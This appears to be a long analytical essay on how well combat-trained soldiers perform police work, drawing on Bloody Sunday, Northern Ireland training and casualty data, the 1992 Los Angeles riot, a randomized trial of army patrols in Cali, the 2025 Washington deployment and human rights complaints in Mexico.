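The paratroopers had rubber bullets and fired some. Like every soldier in Northern Ireland, they also carried the Yellow Card, which required them to use no more force than necessary, to try other means before opening fire, to fire only aimed shots and, with two exceptions, to give a warning first. One exception concerned vehicles. The other allowed a soldier to fire without warning when there was firing in the area or when delay could lead to a death, but only at someone who was using a firearm or bomb or seemed about to. Many of the paratroopers broke the card's rules by cocking their rifles before they saw any target.

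The judges' general explanation was that most of the soldiers who fired probably believed, wrongly, that the IRA was attacking in force. They lost their self-control and forgot or ignored their training, in what the judges called "a serious and widespread loss of fire discipline". An officer of the Green Jackets told the inquiry that a soldier who hears shots and thinks he is under fire will automatically shoot back, and that this is hard to stop once it spreads.

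The findings about individual soldiers are harsher. The judges thought that panic might explain the shooting of Duddy and several people wounded early on, but for most of the deaths they ruled it out or thought it unlikely. They were sure that most of the soldiers who fired at the barricade either believed that nobody there posed a threat or did not care whether anyone did. They reached the same conclusion about Lance Corporal F, whom they held responsible for three deaths there and near the flats. They suggested that such men may have thought the civilians were probably IRA members or supporters who deserved to be shot even if unarmed.

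These two explanations call for different remedies. Practice at judging targets under stress might have helped a frightened soldier who mistook an echo for an attack, but it would have done much less for one who saw everyone in the Bogside as the enemy. The evidence is not enough to establish how many soldiers fit each description, because the judges concluded that many of them had knowingly lied about why they fired.

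### Ballymurphy and the trial of Soldier F

The bereaved families' lawyers argued that soldiers in Northern Ireland had already learned they could shoot with impunity, because the Army's own police investigated them and would be sympathetic. The Saville Inquiry declined to rule on this, because it would have had to examine every earlier shooting as closely as it examined Bloody Sunday.

In August 1971, months before Bloody Sunday, ten people were shot dead in the three days after internment began, in and around Ballymurphy, a district of west Belfast where the Parachute Regiment was operating. They included Hugh Mullan, a priest who had gone to help a wounded man, and Joan Connolly, a mother of eight. In May 2021 a coroner, Siobhan Keegan, found that all ten were entirely innocent. She held the Army responsible for nine of the deaths and found no justification for any of the nine, but could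 not establish who had shot the tenth, John McKerr.

The Ballymurphy killings took place less than six months before Bloody Sunday. The Saville judges said Ford had no reason to worry, but he might have had one if the Army had investigated those killings properly at the time. Still, one earlier episode does not prove that the regiment had a culture of impunity, and the paratroopers in Ballymurphy were not policing a march.

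The first official inquiry into Bloody Sunday, by Lord Chief Justice Widgery in 1972, largely cleared the soldiers. According to The Independent, the findings of the later Saville inquiry contradicted Widgery's, and David Cameron, then prime minister, apologised in the House of Commons on behalf of the country.

Prosecutors eventually charged one man, Lance Corporal F, known in court as Soldier F. They could not use what he had told Saville, because the attorney general had promised witnesses that their evidence to the inquiry would not be used against them. The charges concerned Glenfada Park North, where several soldiers had fired and the inquiry could not say for certain who had shot whom. They did not cover the three deaths for which the inquiry had held him responsible. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Court finds Solder F not guilty* (2025), he faced two counts of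 murder, for Wray and William McKinney, and five of attempted murder. Judge Patrick Lynch, sitting without a jury in Belfast, acquitted him on all seven counts on 23 October 2025.

IrishCentral quoted the judge as saying that soldiers E, F, G and H "were responsible for the deaths and woundings", and The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported his view that the soldiers had lost all sense of military discipline and fired with intent to kill. But the prosecution had relied heavily on old statements by two of the other soldiers, whom the defence could not cross-examine, and he ruled that the evidence was not enough to convict. Just Security noted the following month, when a new bill on killings from the conflict was still pending, that Soldier F is the only British Army veteran ever charged over Bloody Sunday.

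### Training for the streets

After Bloody Sunday, the British government kept its soldiers on the streets and sent more. In March 1972 London suspended the Northern Ireland government and took direct control of security. At the end of July it sent extra battalions to clear the no-go areas in Operation Motorman, bringing the Army's strength in Northern Ireland to more than 20,000 men. The RUC could not have cleared these areas, and nationalists would not have accepted the RUC there. Soldiers' poor performance as police does little to restrain a government that has no better force to send. The judges also found that Bloody Sunday had strengthened the IRA, which gave London more reason to keep troops in Northern Ireland.

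The Army went into Northern Ireland in 1969 with riot drills from its colonial campaigns, and battalions largely trained themselves for the new work. In 1972 it set up the Northern Ireland Training Advisory Team, whose instructors had recent experience of the province. One branch worked mainly at Hythe and Lydd, on the Kent coast. Another trained the regiments in West Germany, where the Army built a mock town at Sennelager that soldiers called Tin City.

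Companies patrolled these mock streets while other soldiers, dressed as civilians, played shoppers, rioters and gunmen. A patrol might face an angry crowd with a sniper behind it, and instructors then reviewed what each man had done. On special ranges, armed and harmless figures appeared in doors and windows, and the soldier had a moment to decide whether the Yellow Card allowed him to fire. Soldiers also practised house searches, vehicle checkpoints and arrests. The Army rewrote the card several times, and the 1980 version stated plainly that firearms were a last resort.

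The Army built up this system over several years, and each battalion had to go through it again before its next tour. Most infantry tours lasted four months. Preparation commonly took about two months, or longer for artillery and tank regiments, which first had to learn to work as infantry. By comparison, the course the US National Guard introduced for its crowd-control units in 2025 lasts five days. After the tour, a battalion from Germany also had to relearn its main job, fighting a Soviet invasion, so a four-month tour could take up most of a year.

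The mock towns taught soldiers restraint, but also how to survive ambushes, spot bombs and hunt snipers. According to Sutton's index of deaths, *Bear in mind these dead* (1994), which Sutton later extended to 2001, the IRA killed 417 British soldiers in Northern Ireland during the conflict. No army could train men for those streets as though they were ordinary police. The retrained soldiers knew the rules for shooting much better and had practised applying them, but they still expected an attack.

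### The police take the lead

In 1976 the British government adopted police primacy, a policy under which the RUC would lead on security and the Army would support it. Kenneth Newman, who became chief constable that year, enlarged and re-equipped the force, and early in 1977 he and the Army's commander signed a directive setting out the new relationship. In much of Northern Ireland police riot squads now faced the crowds, and soldiers came when the police asked for them. The Army still dominated in the most dangerous places, such as rural south Armagh.

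The change did not simply replace combat troops with an ordinary police force. The RUC travelled in armoured vehicles and carried rifles and submachine guns. In late 1982 one of its specialist units shot dead six people in three incidents in County Armagh. The killings led to an inquiry by John Stalker, an English policeman.

### How much of the fall can training explain?

If the training worked, British soldiers should have killed fewer people for a given amount of violence. Sutton attributes 366 killings to British forces, 300 of them to the regular Army, but his yearly figures do not separate soldiers from police. The table therefore shows his count for all British forces alongside the government's count for the Army alone, which comes from Hansard and covers August 1969 to May 1982. Sutton's yearly column also includes five killings by the Irish Republic's forces, which the table leaves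 out.

| Year | Killings by all British forces (Sutton) | Killings by the Army (official) | Killings by republican groups (Sutton) | British forces' killings per 100 by republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 10 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 1970 | 5 | 5 | 18 | 28 |
| 1971 | 46 | 42 | 98 | 47 |
| 1972 | 87 | 62 | 263 | 33 |
| 1973 | 32 | 26 | 133 | 24 |
| 1974 | 18 | 13 | 149 | 12 |
| 1975 | 8 | 6 | 125 | 6 |
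| 1976 | 16 | 12 | 154 | 10 |
| 1977 | 8 | 7 | 75 | 11 |
| 1978 | 10 | 10 | 63 | 16 |
| 1979 | 2 | 1 | 102 | 2 |
| 1980 | 9 | 4 | 51 | 18 |
| 1981 | 18 | 11 | 71 | 25 |
| 1982 | 12 | 2 (to 1 May) | 83 | 14 |
| 1983 | 12 | – | 61 | 20 |
| 1984 | 12 | – | 48 | 25 |
| 1985 | 5 | – | 48 | 10 |
| 1986 | 5 | – | 40 | 13 |
| 1987 | 9 | – | 71 | 13 |
| 1988 | 10 | – | 70 | 14 |
| 1989 | 4 | – | 54 | 7 |
| 1990 | 10 | – | 52 | 19 |
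| 1991 | 6 | – | 50 | 12 |
| 1992 | 10 | – | 40 | 25 |
| 1993 | 0 | – | 38 | 0 |
| 1994 | 1 | – | 25 | 4 |

British forces killed one more person between 1995 and 2001. The two counts differ most in 1972, when the official total is 66 and Sutton's is 87. The official total covers the Army, the police and the Ulster Defence Regiment, a locally recruited part of the Army. But both counts fell steeply between 1972 and 1975, when battalions began to arrive with the new training.

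The conflict was also becoming less violent. British forces killed an average of 14 people a year between 1974 and 1976, 73 fewer than in 1972. If their killings had fallen at the same rate as killings by republicans, the average would have been about 47. On that measure, lower violence accounts for a little over half of the drop, leaving the rest to training and other changes.

Retraining seems to have had less effect when killings are compared with the amount of gunfire. Police statistics recorded about 10,600 shooting incidents in 1972, 3,200 in 1974, 1,800 in 1975 and 1,900 in 1976. If killings by British forces had fallen at the same rate, they would have averaged about 19 a year from 1974 to 1976, close to the real figure. That would leave only about 5 of the fall of 73 unexplained. This comparison probably understates the effect of training, because the statistics include shots fired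 by soldiers and police, which would have fallen if troops had learned to hold their fire.

The choice of starting year matters too. In 1971, British forces killed 46 people amid only about 1,750 shooting incidents. They were far more restrained by the middle of the decade than in 1971, but most of the fall in killings per shooting incident had come by 1972, before the advisory team could have prepared many battalions.

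Training also can't be credited with all of the unexplained part of the fall, because the fighting changed. Once Motorman had cleared the barricades, the Army could patrol the no-go areas and had less reason to fight its way in. The long gun battles of 1971 and 1972 became rarer as the IRA turned more to bombs and ambushes, and the IRA observed a truce for much of 1975. Mass marches against internment faded, and the government released the last internees in December 1975. A fairer test would have compared trained and untrained battalions on the same streets in the same months, but the Army understandably wanted to train every battalion.

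Police primacy came too late to explain the steepest part of the fall. From 1977 to 1992 British forces killed about nine people a year, fewer than before, but killings by republicans fell faster, so the ratio in the last column rose. By then, much of the killing by British forces had little to do with patrols or crowds. In 1987, for example, all nine people they killed died in one ambush at Loughgall, County Armagh, where special forces soldiers shot a passing motorist and eight IRA men who were attacking a police station.

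Sutton links only a small share of the deaths to crowd control. Of the 189 civilians killed by British forces, he lists 26 who died close to street disturbances and 16 killed by rubber or plastic bullets. Another 10 died in altercations with patrols, and he could find no obvious pattern or reason for 87. The yearly totals are therefore a better guide to how soldiers generally used their rifles than to how they handled crowds.

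The best evidence of how the army handled crowds after the retraining comes from 1981, when ten republican prisoners died on hunger strike and large, angry crowds returned to the streets. British forces killed 18 people that year, more than in any year since 1974. No unit repeated what Support Company had done in the Bogside, which is some evidence that fire discipline had improved. But soldiers and police killed seven people, three of them children, with plastic bullets, which were meant to spare lives.

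## Los Angeles, 1992

Part-time guardsmen and full-time Marines patrolled the 1992 Los Angeles riot within days of each other, and most of them were combat troops with little or no recent practice in riot duty. The riot began on 29 April, when a jury acquitted four police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Crowds attacked drivers and shops in the south-central part of the city, the police withdrew from the first trouble spot, and looting and arson spread across hundreds of square miles. At least 54 people died according to Schnaubelt's *Lessons in Command and Control from the Los Angeles Riots* (1997), and more than 60 according to the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's *Intelligence Lessons Learned from the Los Angeles Riots (29 APR 1992)* (2026). The government eventually deployed more than 10,000 California guardsmen, about 2,000 regular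 soldiers and 1,500 Marines.

### Seventeen hours

Governor Pete Wilson called out 2,000 guardsmen at about nine o'clock on the first evening. They had reported to their armories by four the next morning, but none went onto the streets until 2:35 p.m., some 17 hours after the order.

In 1990 California had given the riot mission mainly to a military police brigade, which was better suited to it but based around San Francisco, about 400 miles from Los Angeles by air. The Guard therefore sent the nearest troops, from the 40th Infantry Division, which was built around tanks and armored infantry. Schmidt (1993), a highway patrolman who had commanded the division's artillery, pointed out in *The California Army National Guard and the Los Angeles Riot* that the state had taken the riot mission away from these units two years earlier.

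Civilian officials had assured the Guard that nobody would need it on the streets, so it had lent thousands of its flak vests, helmets and gas mask filters to the police and fire departments. Its leaders also feared cuts after the Cold War and wanted to show that they were ready for combat, which gave them little reason to spend money preparing for riots. Very few of the soldiers had done any riot training in the past year, and most units had no face shields or batons. They were also short of lock plates, which stop an M16 rifle from firing on full automatic and which Army rules required for riot duty. Scheips (2005) found in *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1945–1992*, the Army's official history, that the Guard had only ten armorers to fit them. The state's senior Guard officer decided to send the troops out without the plates.

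The Guard had cleared the ammunition out of the local armories a few months before, so it was 250 miles to the north. Staff officers expected a helicopter to deliver it by eight in the morning, but nobody had rehearsed the trip. After the helicopter was loaded, a logistics officer diverted it to another base to collect shields and batons. Staff there took off some of the ammunition to make room, then held the helicopter until lock plates arrived. It landed near Los Angeles at 1:50 p.m. Schnaubelt, who served in the riot as a Guard intelligence officer, thought these mistakes caused a delay of two to five hours. Even if the ammunition had arrived on time, the police would not have worked out what they wanted the troops to do.

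The Guard's deployment was not slow by military standards. General Delk, who commanded California's guardsmen in the riot, noted in *Military Operations in Los Angeles, 1992* that the Army expects its airborne battalion on alert to have its first aircraft in the air within 18 hours. But the mayor and Governor Wilson were watching the city burn on live television. The Guard's poor start led Wilson to ask for federal troops, also trained for combat, at about one in the morning on 1 May. According to *1992* (Daly 2020), an article in a Marine Corps magazine, the lawyer Warren Christopher, later secretary of state, had urged the mayor to seek federal troops, arguing that the Guard was less effective in riots.

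### Drills for a different riot

The Marines had no training for riots, Daly wrote, though many had fought in the Gulf War the year before. On the morning of Friday 1 May their commander told them they were going to Los Angeles, and white school buses took many of them to an air station south of the city. There they received riot gear and practiced crowd formations in front of television cameras. They went onto the streets the next evening. Chad Cole, then a 19-year-old lance corporal, called it a "crash course". He thought it was enough, because Marines learn quickly, and he put this down to "immediate response to orders". (The Marines sent to Los Angeles in 2025 had roughly 20 hours of such training, according to *The Marines Are in Los Angeles* (2025).)

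The guardsmen had also spent hours on formations from the Army's riot manual, such as "stomp and drag", in which a line of soldiers pushes a crowd back by stamping forward with one foot and dragging the other up behind it. Schnaubelt wrote that the troops "virtually never used" these techniques. Planners had imagined protests like those of the Vietnam years, with a large crowd in one place. The rioters of 1992 looted and burned in many places at once, so there was no massed crowd for a line of soldiers to push back.

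The Army had made the opposite mistake before Kent State, when it cut formation drill. Riot training prepares soldiers better only if planners correctly predict the kind of riot they will face.

The troops mostly manned traffic checkpoints, patrolled and guarded shops rather than clearing crowds. Little violence remained by the time the Marines arrived. The timeline favors Schnaubelt and Delk, who thought that order had returned before the federal forces came, over Scheips, who credited those forces with an immediate, sharp fall in violence. The first federal troops took up positions at 7 p.m. on 2 May, after two nights of curfew and with more than 6,000 guardsmen already out. Eric Bailey's Los Angeles Times report on riding into Compton, a city south of Los Angeles, with one Marine company was headlined *For Marines in L.A., It’s a Battle With Boredom*.

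### "Cover me"

Two Compton police officers went to a house with a group of Marines to respond to a domestic dispute. As they reached the door, somebody inside fired two shotgun rounds of birdshot through it and hit both officers. One of them yelled "Cover me!" and the Marines fired more than 200 rounds into the house, hitting nobody. When the man later surrendered, the police discovered that the couple's children had been inside too.

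The officer wanted the Marines to aim at the house and be ready to shoot if they had to. The Marines had been trained to hear the same words as a request for covering fire, which means shooting at an enemy's position to keep his head down while a comrade moves. Covering fire relies on the volume of shots. The shooters need not see a target, and it succeeds if the enemy stops shooting, even if every bullet misses. The rules for using force at home do not allow shooting of this kind. The man with the shotgun was a threat, but that did not justify firing at a wall with a family behind it.

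The Marines fired because they believed that a policeman they were there to support had just asked them to, so it would be wrong to call this indiscipline. The gunfire they answered was also real, unlike the attack that the paratroopers in Derry thought they had heard. But they had misunderstood the policeman's words, and drill made the mistake worse because it trains troops to respond without stopping to ask what the words mean. The quick obedience that let Cole learn a riot formation in an afternoon also led the Marines to empty their rifles into the house. A less drilled unit might have hesitated for a second or two, and a policeman might have had time to shout something else.

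Schnaubelt and Daly both took the story from Delk's 1995 book on the riots, *Fires & Furies*, so they do not confirm it independently. Delk also had a stake in it, because he thought the Guard had restored order before the federal troops arrived and resented the suggestion that it needed rescuing. Scheips, working partly from Army records, described what is almost certainly the same incident but mentioned no misunderstanding. In his version, seven Marines fired on a gunman in a private dwelling to help get two wounded policemen to safety, and a police SWAT team then arrested the man. The shooting is well supported, but the claim that it resulted from a misunderstanding depends on Delk's account. If the reported numbers of Marines and rounds are both right, each Marine fired about 30 rounds, roughly a full magazine, which looks much more like covering fire than like men picking targets.

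Delk also maintained that "cover me" means the same thing to Army soldiers and guardsmen as it does to police. If so, a Guard squad at that door might have held its fire, and the difference was between the Marines and everyone else, not between soldiers and police. Such a difference is easy to fix. An hour going over terms with the Compton officers would probably have helped the Marines more than practicing formations. Schnaubelt described another safeguard. On 7 and 8 May, a group of Guard and police officers listed which tasks suited troops and which didn't, and they classed dealing with a barricaded suspect as unsuitable.

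### The Guard's twenty rounds

Delk counted three occasions when guardsmen fired. Military police, the first unit on the street, fired four rounds at an armed robber who had twice turned his gun on them, and he surrendered unhurt. Two infantrymen fired one round each at a driver who had run down a police officer, wounding the driver. In the third case, a gang member, Victor Rivas, tried to hit guardsmen with his car. They shot at his tires, and when he kept coming they killed him. Scheips counted 14 rounds in that incident, which is consistent with Delk's total of 20 for all three. Rivas was the first civilian killed by troops in a disturbance since Kent State, and an investigation concluded that the guardsmen had acted in self-defense.

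Some 10,000 armed Guardsmen fired 20 rounds, which is very few, especially in a city where the Guard received reports of thirty shooting incidents in a single night. Delk wrote that "only 20 rounds were fired in Los Angeles", but that count leaves out the Marines.

He compared the figure with the Watts riot of 1965, when California sent 13,393 guardsmen into the same city. He wrote that there was considerable machine-gun fire in Watts and that the troops used a great deal of ammunition, in sizes up to .50 caliber, a round made for heavy machine guns. He gave no count for Watts, so the size of the difference is unclear from his account. But the Guard almost certainly fired less in 1992, even though most of the men carried rifles that could still fire on automatic.

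Delk's explanation counts against the view that training for war makes soldiers worse at police work. He credited young sergeants. To prepare for battle, the division had spent years teaching them to make decisions without an officer beside them. In Compton, one sergeant and five soldiers looked after a whole shopping center, night after night. Schmidt likewise thought that the soldiers' combat skills had transferred easily after refresher training.

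Other things had also changed since Watts. After 1970, the states accepted the Army's tighter limits on deadly force. Scheips noted that the Guard in 1965 was mostly white and faced a hostile Black community, while the division in 1992 had a Mexican-American commander and roughly matched the ethnic makeup of the districts it came from. Many residents applauded the troops and sent them food. It is impossible to tell from the accounts how much each of these contributed.

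Major General Marvin Covault, who took command of all the troops on 1 May, told them to keep their magazines in their pouches unless they faced a specific threat. Most guardsmen kept a magazine in the rifle anyway, and their officers let them because they thought an accidental shot was a smaller risk than a soldier being killed while loading. At Kent State, by contrast, the rifles already had a round in the chamber.

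The Guard's 20 rounds and the Marines' 200 are a poor measure of the difference between the two forces. The Marines fired all of theirs in one incident, after two policemen beside them were shot and someone shouted. No guardsman faced that situation. Without that call to Compton, the Marines might not have fired at all, and people might now cite them as an example of restraint.

### A commander who held his troops back

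President George H. W. Bush invoked the Insurrection Act, so the Posse Comitatus Act did not bar the troops from enforcing the law. Yet once the Guard came under federal command, it went from meeting nearly all police requests to meeting about 20 percent. An official review for the city's police commissioners, led by the former FBI director William Webster, blamed the drop on the federal commander, Major General Marvin Covault, who it found had misread the Posse Comitatus Act. Many people blamed the act itself.

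Schmidt offered a third explanation after interviewing Buck Revelle, the FBI official in charge of the federal effort. Revelle told him that he and Covault knew the act did not apply. Revelle said they kept the troops out of police work because the riot was over and because the federal agents on hand, unlike the soldiers, knew the law of arrest and the minimum use of force. Covault said it was not the military's mission to solve the city's crime problem, "nor were we trained to do so".

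This is a clear case of the informal barrier limiting the use of troops, because the law did not prevent them from policing and there is no sign that soldiers refused. But the barrier took effect only after the president had sent the troops, and it only narrowed what they did. Covault also wanted to get his men home, and Revelle was recalling the decision months later, after it had been criticized.

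The restraint slowed the troops down. A request for them now took six to eight hours to approve, and moving a squad across the street counted as a new mission. Schnaubelt found this exasperating but saw a reason for it. A few soldiers' mistakes in a city can undo a brigade's work, whereas one squad can hardly lose a campaign in a war.

### Where the mismatch lay

Missing equipment delayed the Guard, but no one has identified a death that resulted from it. Shields and batons would have mattered against a massed crowd, but none formed. The lack of lock plates was dangerous, but sergeants kept the danger under control. Most of these were storage and transport problems that a government could fix before the next riot if it had learned the lesson.

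The troops' lack of police skills did more damage, but only when they joined the police in tasks such as going to a door with a suspect inside. Guarding a shop or a crossroads takes little more than patience and some judgment about when to shoot, and infantrymen and tank crews did it well. The Guard was better prepared for joint police work because it had been helping the police with drug cases for years, not because of its riot drill. Its officers already knew how to agree with a police commander on what soldiers should and shouldn't do.

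There are some signs of a hostile outlook among the troops, but little sign that it caused harm. The Marines at the Compton house could have fired without feeling hostile toward anyone in the street. In a 2017 memoir in The Federalist, a Guard officer recalled making his reluctant soldiers take the rounds out of their chambers and telling them, "This is America, not Lebanon," evidently because he thought they needed the reminder. Covault's intelligence staff began by analyzing the threat from the county's 40,000 or more gang members, and one recommendation from the operation was more training in low intensity conflict, the Army's term at the time for guerrilla war and other operations short of full-scale war.

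## Soldiers on patrol in Cali and Mexico: measured effects

Kent State and Bloody Sunday became famous because soldiers killed people there, so they are a poor guide to how troops usually perform as police. A better test compares many streets where soldiers patrolled with similar streets where they did not. Researchers have done this in Cali, in Washington, D.C., and across Mexico. They all studied patrols against crime, which is a different task from crowd control, so a soldier who can search a suspect properly may still be dangerous when facing a crowd of protesters.

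### The Cali experiment

Cali is Colombia's third largest city, and its homicide rate in 2018 was 46.7 per 100,000 residents, more than triple that of Bogotá, the capital. The city responded with Plan Fortaleza, a program of nightly army patrols in two violent districts with about 215,000 residents. Blair and Weintraub (2023) evaluated the patrols in *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, which they believe was the first randomized trial of soldiers doing police work. City officials had approached Weintraub about an evaluation, according to Brown University (2023), where Blair teaches. Blair recalled that the officials were convinced it would show the patrols worked and give them "ammunition".

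Governments normally send soldiers where violence is already bad or getting worse, which can make the soldiers look ineffective even if they reduce it. Random assignment avoids this problem. In each of 30 neighborhoods, the researchers randomly chose about one block in six to receive patrols, 214 blocks in all. They put the 765 blocks next to a patrolled block in a separate group, because the patrols might push crime onto those blocks or reduce it there too. The other 275 blocks were the comparison group.

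From 30 September to 18 November 2019, seven or eight teams of six to eight soldiers patrolled every weekday between 5 p.m. and midnight. They carried assault rifles and wore helmets and flak jackets. They checked identity papers and business licenses, searched people for drugs and weapons, set up roadblocks and detained suspects. Each chosen block was supposed to get 30 minutes of patrol roughly every six days, but the soldiers stayed about 11 minutes on average, partly because the blocks were small. Civilian monitors rode with them, guided them to the right blocks and recorded what they did. The trial ended when the army moved the soldiers elsewhere because of nationwide protests.

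Blair and Weintraub then compared the blocks using the city's crime records, complaints of abuse to the Attorney-General's Office and two surveys. The first survey reached about 2,100 residents and business owners during the patrols and in the month afterwards. The second, conducted two to three months after the patrols ended, reached about 7,900.

### Crime during and after the patrols

The patrols made almost no difference to recorded crime while they lasted. Patrolled blocks had 0.003 more crimes each than comparison blocks, which averaged 0.16. Crime did not clearly fall even on weekdays or at night, when the soldiers were out. The margin of error is wide enough that a reduction of about two fifths would still fit the data, although a further statistical test favored no effect. The surveys also showed no change in how many people had been victims of crime.

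Crime seems to have risen after the soldiers left. Between the end of the patrols and the end of the year, patrolled blocks had 0.11 more recorded crimes each, an increase of 69 percent, or about 24 extra crimes across all 214 blocks. This result is shaky. By the usual formula, chance alone would produce so large a gap about 3 percent of the time, but the figure was about 14 percent when the researchers tested this by reshuffling the assignment of blocks by computer. Residents of patrolled blocks also reported seeing more crime, and that result remained statistically significant under the stricter reshuffling test.

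Blair and Weintraub found little sign that the police had left the work to the army. If anything, residents reported more police on these blocks afterwards. The patrols may have made people more watchful and led them to report crimes they would once have ignored, but the crimes people said they had seen, such as drug dealing, were mostly different from those that had increased in the records.

Residents felt no safer. Business owners did, though the evidence for this is weaker. They may have felt safer because they were around when the soldiers came by and sometimes sold them food and water.

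The trial cannot show that soldiers did worse than police officers would have done with the same 11 minutes. Police were present on all the blocks, and the trial added soldiers to some of them, but no group of blocks received extra police patrols instead. The main results also combine soldiers from the Special Forces, many of whom had fought guerrillas, with soldiers from the Military Police, whose usual work may be closer to policing. The trial is therefore a better test of the city's program than of the effect of combat training.

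### Washington, 2025

Results on crime were more favorable in the Washington deployment. On 11 August 2025 President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency in the city and sent in National Guard troops and federal agents. Gonzalez (2026), in *Do Military Deployments Reduce Crime?*, compared 25 police areas where reporters had seen federal personnel with 274 areas in nearby suburbs and Baltimore. To remove seasonal patterns, Gonzalez subtracted the changes from around the same date in earlier years.

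The deployment prevented about five robberies, 44 thefts and 20 car thefts a week across the 25 areas. It had no detectable effect on homicides or burglaries. Assaults with dangerous weapons rose by about three a week, all without firearms. Gonzalez thinks the most likely cause is clashes during arrests, protests and other encounters with the security forces. The fall in robberies held up in nearly every check that used areas outside the city for comparison, but the rise in assaults was not statistically significant in some of them.

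When Gonzalez compared patrolled areas with unpatrolled ones inside Washington, the effects disappeared. The patrols may have reduced crime in neighboring areas too, which would hide the difference. But the same pattern would appear if something else had reduced crime across the city at the same time. Restaurant bookings and transit use also fell, so there may have been fewer people on the streets to rob.

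Gonzalez put the benefits over 30 days at $6.45 million and the cost of the Guard alone at about $90 million. That is a strong argument against the deployment as a way to cut crime, but it is weak evidence on whether soldiers are bad at policing. The study cannot separate the Guard's effect from that of the federal agents, who were trained in law enforcement. The troops also went near the city's landmarks, not to the areas with the most crime. If the Guard did reduce robberies, it may have done so mainly by being visible, which takes little police skill.

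### Who committed the abuses in Cali

A more central argument against using soldiers is that they may mistreat people. In Cali, they seldom seem to have done so. The monitors recorded one minor case of verbal abuse by a soldier and no physical abuse. In the first survey, 10 of 2,085 people reported abuse by soldiers, and the researchers interviewed all ten at least 11 days after the patrols had ended.

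Abuse by the police was more common, and it seems to have increased. Residents of patrolled blocks were 3.7 percentage points more likely to report it than residents of comparison blocks, where about 1.5 percent did. This result also weakened under the stricter test, and official complaints did not rise. Blair and Weintraub suggest that police abuse may have increased because Colombian law lets soldiers detain suspects but allows only police to arrest them, so each suspect the soldiers stopped could have given the police another chance to abuse someone.

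The soldiers knew that civilian monitors were watching them, which may have improved their behavior. Blair and Weintraub think this effect was small, because the same monitors rode with the same patrols for weeks and residents would have been watching anyway. But the trial cannot show how soldiers behave on longer deployments when nobody is keeping a record.

### Complaints in Mexico

Mexico's deployment has lasted much longer. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón made the army the lead force against the drug cartels, and his successors kept it in that role. Flores-Macías and Zarkin (2024), in *The Consequences of Militarized Policing for Human Rights*, studied how this affected complaints of abuse. They had to win a series of appeals against official secrecy to learn where the army had operated, and then combined those records with complaints to the National Human Rights Commission,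 an independent public body. Between 2000 and 2016 the commission received 12,437 complaints of serious abuse by federal security forces, including torture, arbitrary detention and killing.

Soldiers were not assigned to Mexican towns at random, so the researchers matched each municipality where the army began police work with others that had the same history of deployments over the previous three years. They gave more weight to matches with similar homicide rates, cartel wars, population, wealth and past complaints. Then they compared how complaints changed in the two groups.

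Serious complaints rose by 0.42 per 100,000 people in the year the army arrived, and were 0.43 to 0.61 higher in each of the next three years. Municipalities without soldiers averaged 0.28, so these are increases of 150 to 218 percent. The first-year increase is about one extra complaint for every 240,000 people, though many victims in Mexico are afraid to complain about the army.

Complaints did not rise when soldiers went to help after floods and earthquakes, so the mere sight of troops does not seem to prompt them. Complaints about the public health and social security agency also did not rise when soldiers arrived to patrol, which suggests that people in those towns had not become readier to complain in general.

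The figures, however, leave out abuse by town and state police, because the commission handles complaints about federal bodies. The researchers counted complaints against the army, the navy and the federal police together. If soldiers took over work from a brutal town police force, complaints about federal forces would rise even if residents were no worse off. The 150 percent figure therefore measures the effect of sending the army, and does not compare soldiers with the police they worked beside or replaced.

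Flores-Macías and Zarkin came closer to that comparison with data from nine states where soldiers and federal police ran joint operations. The army drew 35.7 serious complaints a year per 1,000 personnel, compared with 19 for the federal police. Before the joint operations, the federal police had the higher rate in all nine states. This is the best numerical evidence in these studies that soldiers are worse at police work than police, but it rests on nine state averages, and soldiers may have taken the more dangerous jobs within each operation.

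### Training, danger, orders or impunity

Even if soldiers commit more abuse, their combat training may not be the reason. The matching accounts for how dangerous each place is only as far as homicide rates and the other measures capture it. If commanders sent soldiers to a town because of intelligence about a coming cartel war, the matched towns would be safer than that town despite having similar measures.

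Orders and impunity are even harder to separate from training, because deploying the army brings all three. The head of a Mexican human rights organization told Flores-Macías and Zarkin that soldiers attribute abuse to following orders, the culture of their organization and the belief that they won't be punished. A human rights lawyer said civilian authorities protect soldiers because they are afraid to take on such cases. The families' lawyers in Derry made a similar argument about the British Army.

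The complaint rate for the federal police rose in all nine states during the joint operations with the army. If combat training were the main cause, that rate should have stayed about the same. The police may have copied the soldiers, or both forces may have responded to the same pressure from above to produce arrests.

Research on torture also suggests that incentives matter. *Fabricated Justice* (Fuentes and Juárez, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Beatriz Magaloni and Luis Rodriguez, who found that nearly 70 percent of detainees from the period of joint operations reported torture. In 2008 Mexico began a court reform that restricted the use of confessions made without a lawyer. The reform reduced institutionalized torture by about 19 percent without changing how soldiers trained for war. Later work by Magaloni and a colleague found that the authorities then turned to planting drugs and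 weapons on suspects. Police as well as soldiers had reason to extract confessions, so police training did not protect detainees from torture.

Some evidence suggests that better training helped. The gap in complaints between towns with and without soldiers narrowed after about six years of continuous deployment. The army at first taught its soldiers mainly international law, and later added lessons on respecting human rights when detaining people. But human rights groups were also pressuring the government in those years, so the improvement may have come from soldiers' fear of exposure, as it may have in Cali.

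The soldiers in Cali served in a short program, accompanied by civilian monitors, and could not make arrests. The Mexican army led an open-ended campaign and faced little risk of prosecution. Both forces were trained for war, so the contrast suggests that supervision and accountability affect abuse more than combat training does, though two countries are too few to prove it. A proper test would randomly assign soldiers and police to similar streets under the same orders and with the same risk of punishment, which neither study did.

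The figures on violence have the same weakness. Slides published by the National Academies cite a 2018 estimate by Flores-Macías that using the military for law enforcement added 17 homicides per 100,000 people in Mexico. But the government was also killing and capturing cartel leaders, which set rival gangs fighting over territory. Police using the same strategy might have caused a similar increase.

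Flores-Macías and Zarkin accept that some tasks may justify using the armed forces, such as raids on heavily armed cartel leaders. These raids are much closer to the work soldiers train for than patrolling a neighborhood for years.

### Why voters want soldiers anyway

Many Latin Americans favor using soldiers against crime. *Mano dura* (Blair, Mendoza-Mora and Weintraub, 2025) cites a 2012 survey in which 78 percent of people across 19 countries agreed that soldiers should help fight crime and violence. Fuentes and Juárez put support at about 72 percent in 2014. Support that year ranged from 54.9 percent in Chile to 83.1 percent in El Salvador, according to Global Americans' *Militarizing the Police Undermines Democratic Governance*. These surveys are old, but AP (2026) reported that disaffected voters in the region were embracing heavy-handed security policies despite concerns about human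 rights and democracy.

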